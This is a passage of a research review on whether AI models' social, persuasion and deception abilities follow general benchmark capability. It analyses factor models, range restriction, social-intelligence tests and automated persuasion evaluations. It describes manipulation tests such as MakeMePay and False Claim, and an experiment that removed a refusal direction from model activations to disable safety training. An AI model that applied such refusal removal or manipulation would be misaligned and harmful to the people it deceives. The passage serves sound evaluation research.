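For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their formula for models that reason step by step is log-odds = 2.04 × log₁₀(*C*) − 5.53. *C* is the compute, in units of 10²¹ operations, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the ability of the model being tested. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 17% for the smallest Llama 2 model (*C* = 84) and about 61% for the largest (*C* = 840).

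These predictions were generally much better than predictions from compute alone, including on tasks that earlier researchers had thought models suddenly became able to do at a certain size. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas, which gave reasonable forecasts for 20 models released later. Three components consistently predicted better than one, so a single number for general capability was not enough even for technical tasks.

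### Whether any predicted task was social

None of the tasks Ruan and colleagues predicted directly tests a social skill. The tasks were arithmetic, unscrambling words, transcribing pronunciation, answering questions in Persian, school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult puzzles) and two collections of agent tasks. BIG-Bench Hard includes one task on detecting sarcasm, but they predicted only the benchmark's average score. They left out MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, because the open models of the time barely scored above guessing.

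The method also could not have replaced a persuasion test. It predicts strong models' scores on a task from weaker models' scores on the same task, so someone must first test weaker models on that task to estimate β and α. Ruan and colleagues suggest testing 10 to 20 models. The developer's colleague wants to skip the persuasion test, but an observational scaling law for persuasion would require more persuasion testing. Researchers could then use it to estimate how persuasive a strong model is likely to be, based on the pattern among weaker ones.

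### What model size explains

Kearns argues that the large first component is partly a stand-in for model size. To check, Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and split BIG-Bench Hard into 19 tasks. The evaluation counted the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so no model could decline to answer, and the scores measure ability rather than willingness to answer.

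The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of each model's parameter count. Size therefore explains part of the shared variation, but the tasks are still substantially correlated without it. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though, and some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of training text, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

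Kearns then joined a factor model to a scaling law. In an ordinary factor model the factors can take any values. In this combined model, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, each one depends on size:

capability = *w* × log(parameters) + remainder

Scores then depend on the capabilities plus an error specific to each task, on a logistic scale that allows for guessing.

An ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor with 72% of the variance the tasks share. The combined model gave three sizeable factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets this as removing a dominant factor that was a proxy for size, but the evidence for that is weak. The logistic scale without any size term gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale accounts for nearly all of the difference. Parameter count also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant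 factor.

Kearns then compared how well the two approaches predict scores. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the weakest 80% of models' scores on the missing task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error, strongest 20% of models | Error on sarcasm detection |
|---|---|---|
| Combined factor and size model | 1.156 | 0.528 |
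| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 | 0.527 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | 3.260 |

The combined model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about ordering events in time. Both methods did much better than parameter count alone.

Sarcasm detection is the nearest thing to a social test in this set, and both methods predicted it about as well as the typical task. That is modest evidence that understanding what a speaker means follows general capability. The test has 178 questions with two options each, and recognising sarcasm is a long way from changing someone's mind. (Another task in the set, "Web of lies", sounds like a test of deception but is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.)

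Scores also correlate because leaderboard models often descend from the same base models. If a base model is good at both mathematics and following instructions, its descendants tend to be good at both, even if the two abilities are unrelated. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model in data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. It finds three abilities: general problem-solving contributes to instruction following, which contributes to mathematical reasoning.

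If that chain is right, improving general problem-solving would raise mathematics scores, but training on mathematics alone would not necessarily raise other scores. The correlations would then come from something between a single ability and many separate ones. The researchers inferred the direction of influence from existing scores, without changing any model, so their conclusion depends on assumptions such as linear effects. None of the six benchmarks tests persuasion or deception, so neither could have appeared in the chain.

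### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same, with a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

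Growth over time is a third possible explanation. The three have different consequences for persuasion:

| Why scores rise together | What would break the link with persuasion |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Nothing a developer does in training |
| Growth in compute and over time | Comparing models of the same size and date |
| Separate work on each skill | A developer working on persuasion much more, or much less, than its rivals |

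AI history offers examples of both of Epoch AI's worlds. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of the component that separates Claude models from the rest. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence for that world. They would have less reason to buy such data if improving one ability improved everything, although skills learned in these environments may still carry over to other tasks.

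To tell these explanations apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that no model has seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

Persuasion is an interesting candidate for this test. Leaderboards rarely include it, so developers have had little reason to train for it to raise their rankings. But the internet is full of advertising and argument, so ordinary training text may cover persuasion well. If so, it would improve with compute even if no developer worked on it. Researchers have examined this prediction in trials with people.

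### How much is growth over time

Krakauer tried to separate general capability from growth over time. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and the first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores.

Krakauer then removed the linear effect of release date from each benchmark, which lowered the first component's share of the variance to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The shared rise in scores over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not most of it. The correction does not remove differences between large and small models released at the same time, so not all of the remaining 77% is evidence of one underlying ability.

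Krakauer also split the models by period, using the four benchmarks with the most complete scores:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as the general factor weakening while models specialise.

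The 64% can't support that interpretation because it comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, even random scores give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer notes that this period has too few models for a statistical test and calls the result descriptive. When Krakauer pooled the models from all four periods, the first component stayed above 90%.

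The paper also contains numerical errors. It reports 28 positive correlations, which is right for eight benchmarks, but one passage attributes them to six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs. For the last period, it reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 and a first component that explains 64% of the variance. These figures are inconsistent, because 64% implies a first eigenvalue of 2.56, and the two eigenvalues would then add up to more than 4, the maximum for four standardised tests. The likely cause is a scaling factor that matters only in tiny samples, and correcting for it gives a second eigenvalue of about 1.4.

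An earlier decline is better supported. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, which had seven models each, and the component passed parallel analysis in both. But this happened before reasoning models spread, and Krakauer attributes it to developers adopting different designs.

Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper describes the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. Most of the effect comes from the subtraction itself. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. Five remainders with similar variances that always add up to zero have an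 average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete.

Researchers calculating a partial correlation between persuasion and another skill should measure general capability with tests that exclude both. Otherwise, controlling for general capability can hide a real link between the two skills or create an artificial negative one.

### Comparing models of similar ability

Range restriction may also explain the better-supported decline. If two tests have a correlation of *r* across all models and both are standardised, the second score is *r* times the first, plus a remainder with variance 1 − *r*².

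Now keep only models of similar ability, whose first scores have a standard deviation of *u* instead of 1. The remainder varies as much as before, but the part of the second score that the first test predicts now has a variance of only *r*²*u*². The correlation among these models is therefore

restricted *r* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If two skills correlate at 0.8 across a full set of models, then among models whose scores spread 30% as widely, the correlation falls to 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.24 / 0.646, or about 0.37. The shared variance drops from 64% to 14%, although the relationship between the two skills hasn't changed.

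| Correlation across all models | Half the spread | 30% of the spread | 10% of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scatter around the line is the same at every level, and that selection is based on the first test. Real benchmarks violate these assumptions somewhat, especially when scores bunch up near 100%.

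Krakauer's first component fell from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. The table shows that halving the spread of ability would be enough to cause this. The spread may well have shrunk, because the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% over the same period, leaving less room at the top of each benchmark. The general factor could therefore look weaker simply because the models had become more alike.

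Ruan and colleagues' 77 models vary in compute by a factor of almost 50,000, so a large first component is unsurprising. Such a wide range is a problem in Ilić's sample too. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It suggests that this helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath.

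Range restriction can also make social skills look more separate from technical skills than they are. A weak correlation between persuasion and technical skill among a handful of leading models would not show that persuasion is a separate skill, because a correlation of 0.37 within such a group is compatible with one of 0.8 across all models.

The developer mainly wants to know how precisely a technical score predicts a persuasion score. If persuasion did correlate 0.8 with technical skill across all models, and scores were normally distributed, a model two standard deviations below average on technical tests would have about a 0.4% chance of being above average at persuasion. The chance would be about 9% for a model one standard deviation below average and 50% for a model of average technical skill. Even with a correlation this strong, the colleague's argument would work only for models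 far below average on technical tests.

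## Written tests of social and emotional understanding

Written tests are the easiest way to add a social skill to a table of benchmark scores. The model reads about a social situation and answers questions about what the people in it feel or what one of them should do next. Because nobody reacts to the answers, these tests measure social reasoning but provide little evidence about persuasion or deception. They can still show whether one social skill correlates with the general factor, a question psychologists debated about people long before language models existed.

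### The dispute about people

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1920 about social intelligence, the ability to understand other people and deal with them wisely. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, regarded it as general intelligence applied to social situations. Herbert Marlowe argued in 1986 that it was a separate ability.

In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave 688 college students tests of five traditional abilities, such as abstract reasoning and visual processing, and tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They compared several factor structures. One that fitted adequately was a hierarchy in which the tests load on broad abilities, including emotional intelligence, and the broad abilities load on a general factor. Emotional intelligence had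 a loading of 0.80 on the general factor.

This result gives both sides some support, because the general factor explains 64% of the variance in emotional intelligence and the other 36% is independent of it. The general factor explains less of the variance in any single test. If an emotion test has a loading of 0.7 on emotional intelligence, its loading on the general factor is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the general factor explains only 31% of its variance.

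We can't assume language models have the same structure. Everyone in MacCann's sample had a lifetime of practice with other people, whereas a model's social experience depends on its training text and its developer's choices in post-training.

### Two tests with opposite results

The earliest well-known result for language models suggested that emotional understanding hardly differs from general capability. Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench (2023) has 60 questions, each asking the model to read a dialogue and rate how strongly a character would feel several emotions. Paech reported a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU, so the two tests share 94% of their variance. He suggested that EQ-Bench might measure something like broad intelligence.

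In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models nine academic benchmarks and a new test of social intelligence called SESI. SESI scores correlated less with the academic scores than the academic scores did with one another.

SESI has 500 four-option questions, 100 for each of five social abilities. Xu and colleagues built them from popular posts on a Reddit relationship advice forum. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo condensed each post into a short situation and a question, then condensed the five most popular replies into a one-sentence correct answer.

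Many of the wrong options in SESI are sensible answers to a different question about the same situation. In one example, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying for over a month and going through the poster's belongings. If the question is how to deal with him, the correct answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and ask for a lock on the bedroom door. One wrong option is that the poster may feel frustrated and violated, which is the correct answer when the question is how the poster feels. So SESI partly measures the ability to notice what the question is.

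The table below gives correlations calculated from the published scores of 12 of the 13 models. RACE consists of English reading exams for school students.

| | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SESI, 12 models | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SESI, without davinci | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| MMLU, without davinci | | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The model davinci, an early version of GPT-3 without post-training, got 0.4% on SESI. Random guessing would give 25%, so davinci almost certainly failed to state its answers in a form the grading software could read. Its score doesn't measure its social understanding, and removing it raises all three SESI correlations.

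Xu and colleagues are right that SESI is less closely related to MMLU than BIG-Bench Hard is. But SESI is about as closely related to reading comprehension as MMLU is, so by the same reasoning MMLU could be called distinct from reading comprehension. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.53 runs from about −0.06 to 0.85.

Range restriction can't explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.53. By the formula in the previous section, the spread in general ability would have to shrink to about 16% of its original size to reduce the correlation that much. But Xu and colleagues' models scored from 25% to 81% on MMLU.

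The difficulty of the SESI questions matters more. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the best SESI score, only 55.2%, and GPT-4 got 54.4% even though it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all nine academic tests. Leaving out davinci, the standard deviation of the models' scores was about 7 percentage points on SESI and 18 on MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the answer key, which may have given it an advantage. The key is based on what Reddit users agreed on, so a model with better judgment than the average commenter could lose points.

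EQ-Bench questions ask what someone feels, which a model can work out by reading carefully, but many SESI questions ask what someone should do, so the answer depends partly on the model's habits. When Xu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each model, the most common problem in most models was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance toward someone who had caused harm, however serious. They suspect that this comes from post-training, which rewards models for being helpful and harmless in general.

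An experiment in which the researchers began the prompt by telling each model that it was agreeable or disagreeable supports this explanation. All six models they tried scored higher when told they were disagreeable. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, scored 46.4% with no assigned personality and 56.0% with the disagreeable one. Telling models to be highly socially intelligent lowered their scores.

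One sentence in the prompt therefore changed Mixtral's score by almost 10 points, compared with a gap of 23 points between the best and worst models, excluding davinci. Mixtral's abilities were the same in both conditions, so a low SESI score may reflect a model's default behaviour more than a lack of social understanding. The distinction between ability and willingness applies here too, even though SESI is a multiple-choice test and no model refuses to answer.

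### Models that play a character

Later tests moved closer to behaviour. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese and had the stories translated into English. The model plays the main character, who has a goal such as escaping a bully. At each branch the model picks the character's next line from about two options, and its choices lead to one of several endings. A typical story has nine or ten possible paths, and only one or two achieve the goal. The model also answers 2,493 separate multiple-choice questions that test whether it can recognise which line shows a given skill, such as persuasion.

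Chen and colleagues tested 19 models, from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Within each family of open models, larger models generally did better. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 achieved the goal in 33.9% of the Chinese stories, the 14-billion version in 37.2%, the 32-billion version in 38.8% and the 72-billion version in 40.3%. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result of any model, 47.1%, while 20 graduate students averaged 61.8%.

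Scores on the different parts of Chen and colleagues' test are closely related. Across the 19 models, achieving goals and recognising skills have a correlation of 0.95. Stories in which characters help or cooperate with each other have a correlation of 0.94 with "induction" stories, in which the main character tries to get someone to act against their own interests. Scores also rise with model size, so one dimension seems to account for most of the differences between models on this test. That dimension is probably the general factor, though Chen and colleagues don't report correlations with general benchmarks.

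The induction stories are the closest thing to manipulation in any of the written tests, so this result is some evidence that technically weak models are also weak manipulators. But only ten of the stories involve induction, and a model that is good at following a plot will do well on all the stories, whatever they are about.

The models' average scores on the induction stories are more troubling. People achieved the goal about as often there (65%) as in the cooperative stories, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 54% to 27%, and the smallest models got 11% or 12%, roughly what random choices would achieve. Chen and colleagues found that models preferred kind and positive lines even when these led to failure, while people adapted to the goal. The 27% could mean that DeepSeek-R1 can't manipulate people, or that it can but chooses the polite line out of habit. The test can't distinguish these explanations,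 and the high correlation doesn't help, because all the models may share the habit.

Choosing a line is also easier than thinking of one. The researchers asked five models to write the next line themselves and had people compare these lines with the options in the story. On average, 67% of the lines in Chinese and 60% of those in English resembled one of the options, so the options did not cover everything the models would have written.

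### Rankings among leading models

By 2026 leading models had outscored people on some written tests. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of spring 2026 and 14 people on ranking three possible responses to a situation from best to worst. The 137 questions cover 11 social abilities and are set mostly in Chinese contexts. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order is right.

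| | All questions | Communication questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 72.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| People (average) | 70.4% | 51.8% |

Communication was the weakest ability for all five models, and ranking them by it almost reversed their order. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.87 among the models. Qi and colleagues conclude that communication appears to be a relatively independent skill, which more computation or post-training may not reliably improve.

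Twelve questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The best and worst models on communication differ by less than two questions, and with 11 abilities and only five models, the models are likely to fall in a strange order on some ability by chance. The 12 questions are also spread over six narrower skills, about two for each. Claude Opus 4.7 got every "multi-turn communication" question right and Qwen3.6-Plus got every one wrong, but there may have been only two such questions.

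Still, each model took the test three times and usually got a given communication question right every time or wrong every time, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the wrong answers. One question asked how to behave at a first meeting, and 71% of the people ranked bowing at 180 degrees last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness. This resembles the superficial friendliness that Xu and colleagues found in much weaker models two years earlier.

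In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for a separate social ability. They generated 5,702 social situations, most involving two or more characters with something at stake. In one, two former colleagues meet for coffee. One has raised money for his company, and the other is facing a reorganisation at work. Two anonymous models each write the next character's private thoughts and reply. At least three people vote on which response is better, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest ratings, which were close together.

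Wang and colleagues say that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, meaning that the two are almost uncorrelated. As evidence, they name two pairs of models with similar scores on science, coding and agent benchmarks but very different Elo ratings: Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They do not report a correlation between the ratings and those benchmark scores alongside this claim.

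A few pairs of models can't establish that two abilities are uncorrelated. If social and technical scores correlated at 0.8, the part of the social score that the technical score doesn't predict would have a standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times that of social scores across all models. The difference in social score between two models with identical technical scores would then have a standard deviation 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 times as large as the one across all models. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so several pairs like the ones Wang and colleagues name would be expected even with a strong correlation. The smaller models, such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, also came last, which would be surprising if the two abilities were unrelated.

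The better evidence in their data is about differences within social skill. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for different kinds of situation, and when they split the votes for each kind in half, the two halves gave similar rankings. But the rankings for friendship, romance and conflict did not agree closely with one another. The best model for handling a quarrel may therefore not be the best for comforting a friend, and a single "social intelligence" score does not show this.

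This seems to conflict with the 0.94 correlation in Chen and colleagues' data. One likely reason is that they compared models of very different sizes, so the general factor had more influence on the scores. Another is that people's votes reward tone and style, which may vary by situation more than the ability to follow a plot does.

Wang and colleagues also asked the voters to explain their choices. Six of the ten most common themes were about how the character behaved, such as whether it calmed a conflict or solved the problem. Fewer were about whether the model had understood what the characters felt. This supports separating social reasoning from persuasion, because a model that can identify what someone feels may still respond badly.

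They also checked whether language models could replace the human voters. On 152 comparisons, individual people agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time. Four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it 43% to 45% of the time. Random guessing among the four possible verdicts would give 25%. An automated test of social skill that uses a model as its judge could therefore rank models incorrectly, even if the conversations are realistic.

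### Changing one ability inside a model

All the evidence so far compares different models. Another approach is to change a single model and see which abilities change together. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) did this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

One study examined whether safety training that teaches models not to claim to be conscious also damages their theory of mind. In people, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself, so training a model not to do this might harm its ability to attribute them to others. The study used three small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion.

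The researchers averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that the model uses to represent whether it should refuse. When they removed this direction from the activations as the model ran, the model mostly stopped refusing, much as if it had not had the safety training.

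The altered models' ratings of their own agency rose by 2.9 points on a 10-point scale, and their ratings of their own consciousness rose by 2.1 points. They also attributed more of a mind to robots, animals and the ocean. But their scores on three theory-of-mind tests and on MMLU did not change significantly.

| Test | Change after removing the refusal direction | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA (theory of mind) | +2.4 points | 0.49 |
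| HI-ToM (theory of mind) | −4.2 points | 0.06 |
| SimpleToM (theory of mind) | +0.8 points | 0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +2.1 points | 0.16 |

This shows that understanding other minds can be separated from claiming to have a mind. It doesn't show that theory of mind is separate from the general factor, because the theory-of-mind and MMLU scores both stayed about the same. Showing that would require an experiment that changes one but not the other. The drop on HI-ToM is close to statistical significance, so there may be a small effect on theory of mind.

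If safety training had been hiding a model's social reasoning, removing the refusals in this experiment should have raised its scores, but it didn't. A model's score on a theory-of-mind test is therefore probably a fair measure of what it can do on that test, which makes the score useful for inability arguments. This may not hold for persuasion tests, which can trigger refusals.

### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

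A group based mainly at Cambridge, Microsoft Research Asia and the Polytechnic University of Valencia has argued that correlations are a poor way to find out what abilities models have, because they depend on which models researchers compare. The group, called the ADeLe Team after its set of test questions, points out that factor analysis can find an ability only if models differ in it. If nearly all models have the ability, or nearly all lack it, it contributes almost no variance and no factor appears.

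Suppose every current model is an excellent persuader and scores between 90% and 92% on a good persuasion test. The small differences would be mostly noise, so the test would have a low loading on the general factor. The loading would be just as low if every model were hopeless and scored between 8% and 10%. The developer needs to know which of these is true, but can't find out from a factor analysis.

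Published factor analyses of language model benchmark scores disagree, which the ADeLe Team attributes to the changing set of models and the narrow range of tests. New models appear every few months, and a factor found in one generation may be absent from the next. Psychologists have less trouble with this problem because the structure of human abilities changes little over time.

The team also thinks that models' uneven performance is inconsistent with the claim that they have only one to three underlying abilities. This objection is weaker, because performance can be quite uneven even with a strong general factor, as in the four-test example.

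Another approach is to choose the abilities in advance and rate how much of each one a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for this, including logical reasoning, five kinds of knowledge, and "mind modelling and social cognition". Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more.

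For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated 4 on the social scale, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief, and 0 on quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a subset that five people also rated, its average agreement with their consensus was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

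To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions rated no higher on any other scale. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This result does not depend on how other models score.

An inability argument in a safety case needs to establish that a model's skill is below some dangerous level. A position on a fixed scale is at least the right kind of evidence for this, and suits the purpose better than a correlation does. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the ratings. It predicted which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would get right, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.85 for the 15 models they tested.

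Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance and assumed that social reasoning was a separate ability by giving it its own scale, so their results don't settle whether it is. They did find that knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while scores for social cognition, logic and mathematics were higher in models that reason step by step before answering. A small reasoning model that does badly on knowledge tests might therefore still be good at working out what people think, and a developer who relied on the knowledge tests would underestimate it.

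The social cognition results also come from only 343 of the 16,108 benchmark questions, compared with 3,785 for natural science. Most of the questions have a social rating of 0, and only 13 of the 343 were at the highest level. None of the 18 scales measures persuasion or deception. Zhou and colleagues designed the method so that others can add scales, but a persuasion scale would need tasks in which a model has to change someone's mind, which questions with fixed answers can't provide.

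## Automated tests of persuasion

Recruiting people for persuasion tests is slow and expensive, and trying to con them out of their savings would be unethical, so many researchers use a second language model as a simulated persuadee. They instruct the tested model to change the persuadee's mind or get money out of it, and a program or another model scores the result. The developer with the untested model could run such a test without volunteers. Automated tests can also cover enough models to show how persuasion correlates with technical skill, which the factor analyses could not show.

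Researchers had mostly run each automated test of persuasion on a different set of models, which made the results hard to compare. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and found that the tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly, partly because some models declined some of the tasks.

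### Nine tests on fifteen models

The tests cover rational persuasion, which openly engages someone's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by creating a false belief.

| Test | Task for the tested model | Score | Kind | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Change in the persuadee's stated support | Rational | 0.90 |
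| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two debate arguments | How often a judge prefers it to GPT-4's justification | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Change in the person's stated intentions | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a small model trained on people's judgements | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Share of games won | Manipulation | 0.58 |
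| Benign Request | Talk a resisting persuadee into a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | Average amount given, out of $100 | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the persuadee then gives that answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate with two other agents | Shift of the other two towards that answer | Manipulation | Left out |

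In three of the original tests, the tested model also played the persuadee, so a gullible model could look persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues instead used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee in all seven tests that need one, and GPT-4o as the judge in the three tests that need a judge. Neither is among the fifteen tested models, so no model persuaded or graded itself.

Ten of the fifteen models are open models that the researchers ran on their own machines, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The other five are frontier models that they ran through the providers' services: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each test has its own units, such as dollars or points on a scale, so the researchers compared how the tests ranked the models.

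They measured general capability with 300 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 541 prompts of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions on matters such as length and format. They standardised each model's two scores and averaged them. The two benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Neither requires a model to persuade anyone, so both are suitable as controls.

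### How far the rankings agree

Two tests can disagree because they measure different things, or because both are noisy. To tell these apart, Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half at random, scored the models on each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and adjusted the correlation upwards, because half a test is noisier than a whole one. Eight tests met their minimum reliability of 0.80, with values from 0.82 to 0.99.

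Mislead Debate failed with 0.74, and when the researchers ran part of it again, the two runs correlated at only 0.43. Much of the problem seems to come from a 512-token limit on each debate message. Without the limit, the answers were far more consistent, but they ranked the models' persuasiveness quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.21 between the two versions. The researchers left this test out of most of their analysis.

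The correlation between two tests cannot normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two least reliable of the eight remaining tests, that limit is √(0.82 × 0.90) = 0.86.

The actual agreement was far below this. The average rank correlation over the 28 pairs of tests was 0.25, and no pair exceeded 0.73. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29, below the 0.7 commonly expected of two tests of the same thing. Persuasion tests therefore have weak convergent validity. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

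Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. It averaged 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Range restriction probably accounts for part of the drop, since the frontier models' capability scores spread only about a third as widely as those of all fifteen. Five models is also a very small sample. The researchers give a range of −0.16 to 0.19 for the 0.00, but they calculated it by resampling the test items, so it doesn't show how much the figure would change with five other frontier models.

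The smallest models rank near the bottom on most tests, as the colleague's argument would predict. But the ranking of the strongest models, which matter most to regulators, depends heavily on which test the developer runs.

### What general capability explains

Ren, Basart and colleagues introduced the practice of correlating safety tests with general capability in *Safetywashing* (2024) because they worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety gains. They found that many safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. This is not a defect in a persuasion test, because a better reasoner may well be a better persuader, but developers need to know how strong the correlation is.

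The correlation between persuasion scores and general capability varies widely between tests. Subjective Opinion has a rank correlation of 0.90 with capability, and its ranking of the models is closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion test. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that persuasion is almost the same as general capability. Rationale, Reduce Meat, Rewrite Text and MakeMeSay have correlations between 0.58 and 0.65, so each shares roughly 34% to 42% of its variance with capability. The correlation of 0.50 for Benign Request is just within the range that random orderings of fifteen models often produce.

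In MakeMePay, capability is no guide to how much money a model gets, and in False Claim the more capable models score worse.

Controlling for capability lowered the average agreement between the tests' rankings from 0.25 to 0.15. With only fifteen models, controlling for any variable shifts the correlations somewhat, so Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2,000 random orderings of the models in place of capability. Few of these lowered the average agreement as much (*p* = 0.01).

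The average combines increases and decreases. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat have a rank correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63, so capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57. Capability accounts for all of their agreement, and their partial correlation after controlling for it is −0.01.

The reverse happened with False Claim and Reduce Meat. Capability alone would give them a correlation of −0.57 × 0.63 = −0.36, but the actual correlation is higher, at −0.11. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (−0.11 + 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.39.

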